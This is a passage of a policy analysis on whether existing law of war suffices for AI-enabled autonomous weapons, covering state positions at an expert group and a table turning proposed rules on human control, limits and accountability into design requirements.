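Russia argues that the law of war already applies in full to weapons with AI, that these weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. This position has merit because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution are not tied to any technology, so they have covered weapons their drafters never imagined. A treaty full of technical detail could also be out of date before enough states had joined it. India, which is open to more work on the subject, also warned against stigmatising new technology.

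But general duties leave open how much doubt rules out an attack, when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and when an updated weapon needs another legal review, and states disagree on these questions. Austria warned that without legal clarity, states will develop a "myriad of national approaches". If one army treats the activation of a munition as the moment for judging proportionality and another recognises no such moment, both can say they follow existing law.

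Turkey's statement is evidence that the states in the room did not agree on which existing law applies. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it said that accepting the September text did not mean accepting that the text's "must" paragraphs reflect customary law binding on every state. A government that says existing law is enough should be able to say which law it means. The United States also acknowledged that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply.

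New rules can supplement the old ones. A short treaty could settle the disputed points and add the two Red Cross restrictions, while leaving technical standards to documents that are easier to update. Russia would object that this still prohibits weapons before anyone has shown that they are unlawful. The same is true of the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995 before any army had used them widely.

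### Rules as design requirements

A weapon that designers start now may still be in service long after any treaty takes effect, so they do not have to wait until 2028.

| Rule | Standing | What to build |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | US policy | A launch screen on which the commander enters the target type, area, hours and acceptable risk, with nothing filled in beforehand |
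| A weapon is autonomous if it is capable of choosing targets within a category | Expert group's report, not binding | A published list of every mode. If the army doesn't want a mode, engineers remove it from the software instead of disabling it |
| People can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | July draft, apparently kept in substance. The ICRC says existing law already requires it | Launch only in tested conditions, with fixed maximums for area, duration, number of attacks and size of warhead |
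| Control and human judgment | Expert group's report, not binding | A weapon that can narrow its own limits but never widen them, and that keeps them or ends its mission if it loses its link |
| People can understand the weapon's use and effects | Expert group's report, not binding | A test in which commanders predict what the weapon will do in sample cases before they may launch it |
| Responsibility and accountability | Expert group's report, not binding | Records of the software version, the limits and the people who set them, with a copy outside the chain of command |
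| No targeting of people | ICRC proposal | No human category in the target list, and tests that people near an object do not make the weapon more likely to attack it |
| Only objects that are military by nature | ICRC proposal | A closed list, such as artillery, tanks, military radars and warships. The system refers trucks, buses and houses to a person |
| A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons | Company policy or contract | No route by which that supplier's model can trigger a strike, and a tested replacement in case the supplier withdraws |
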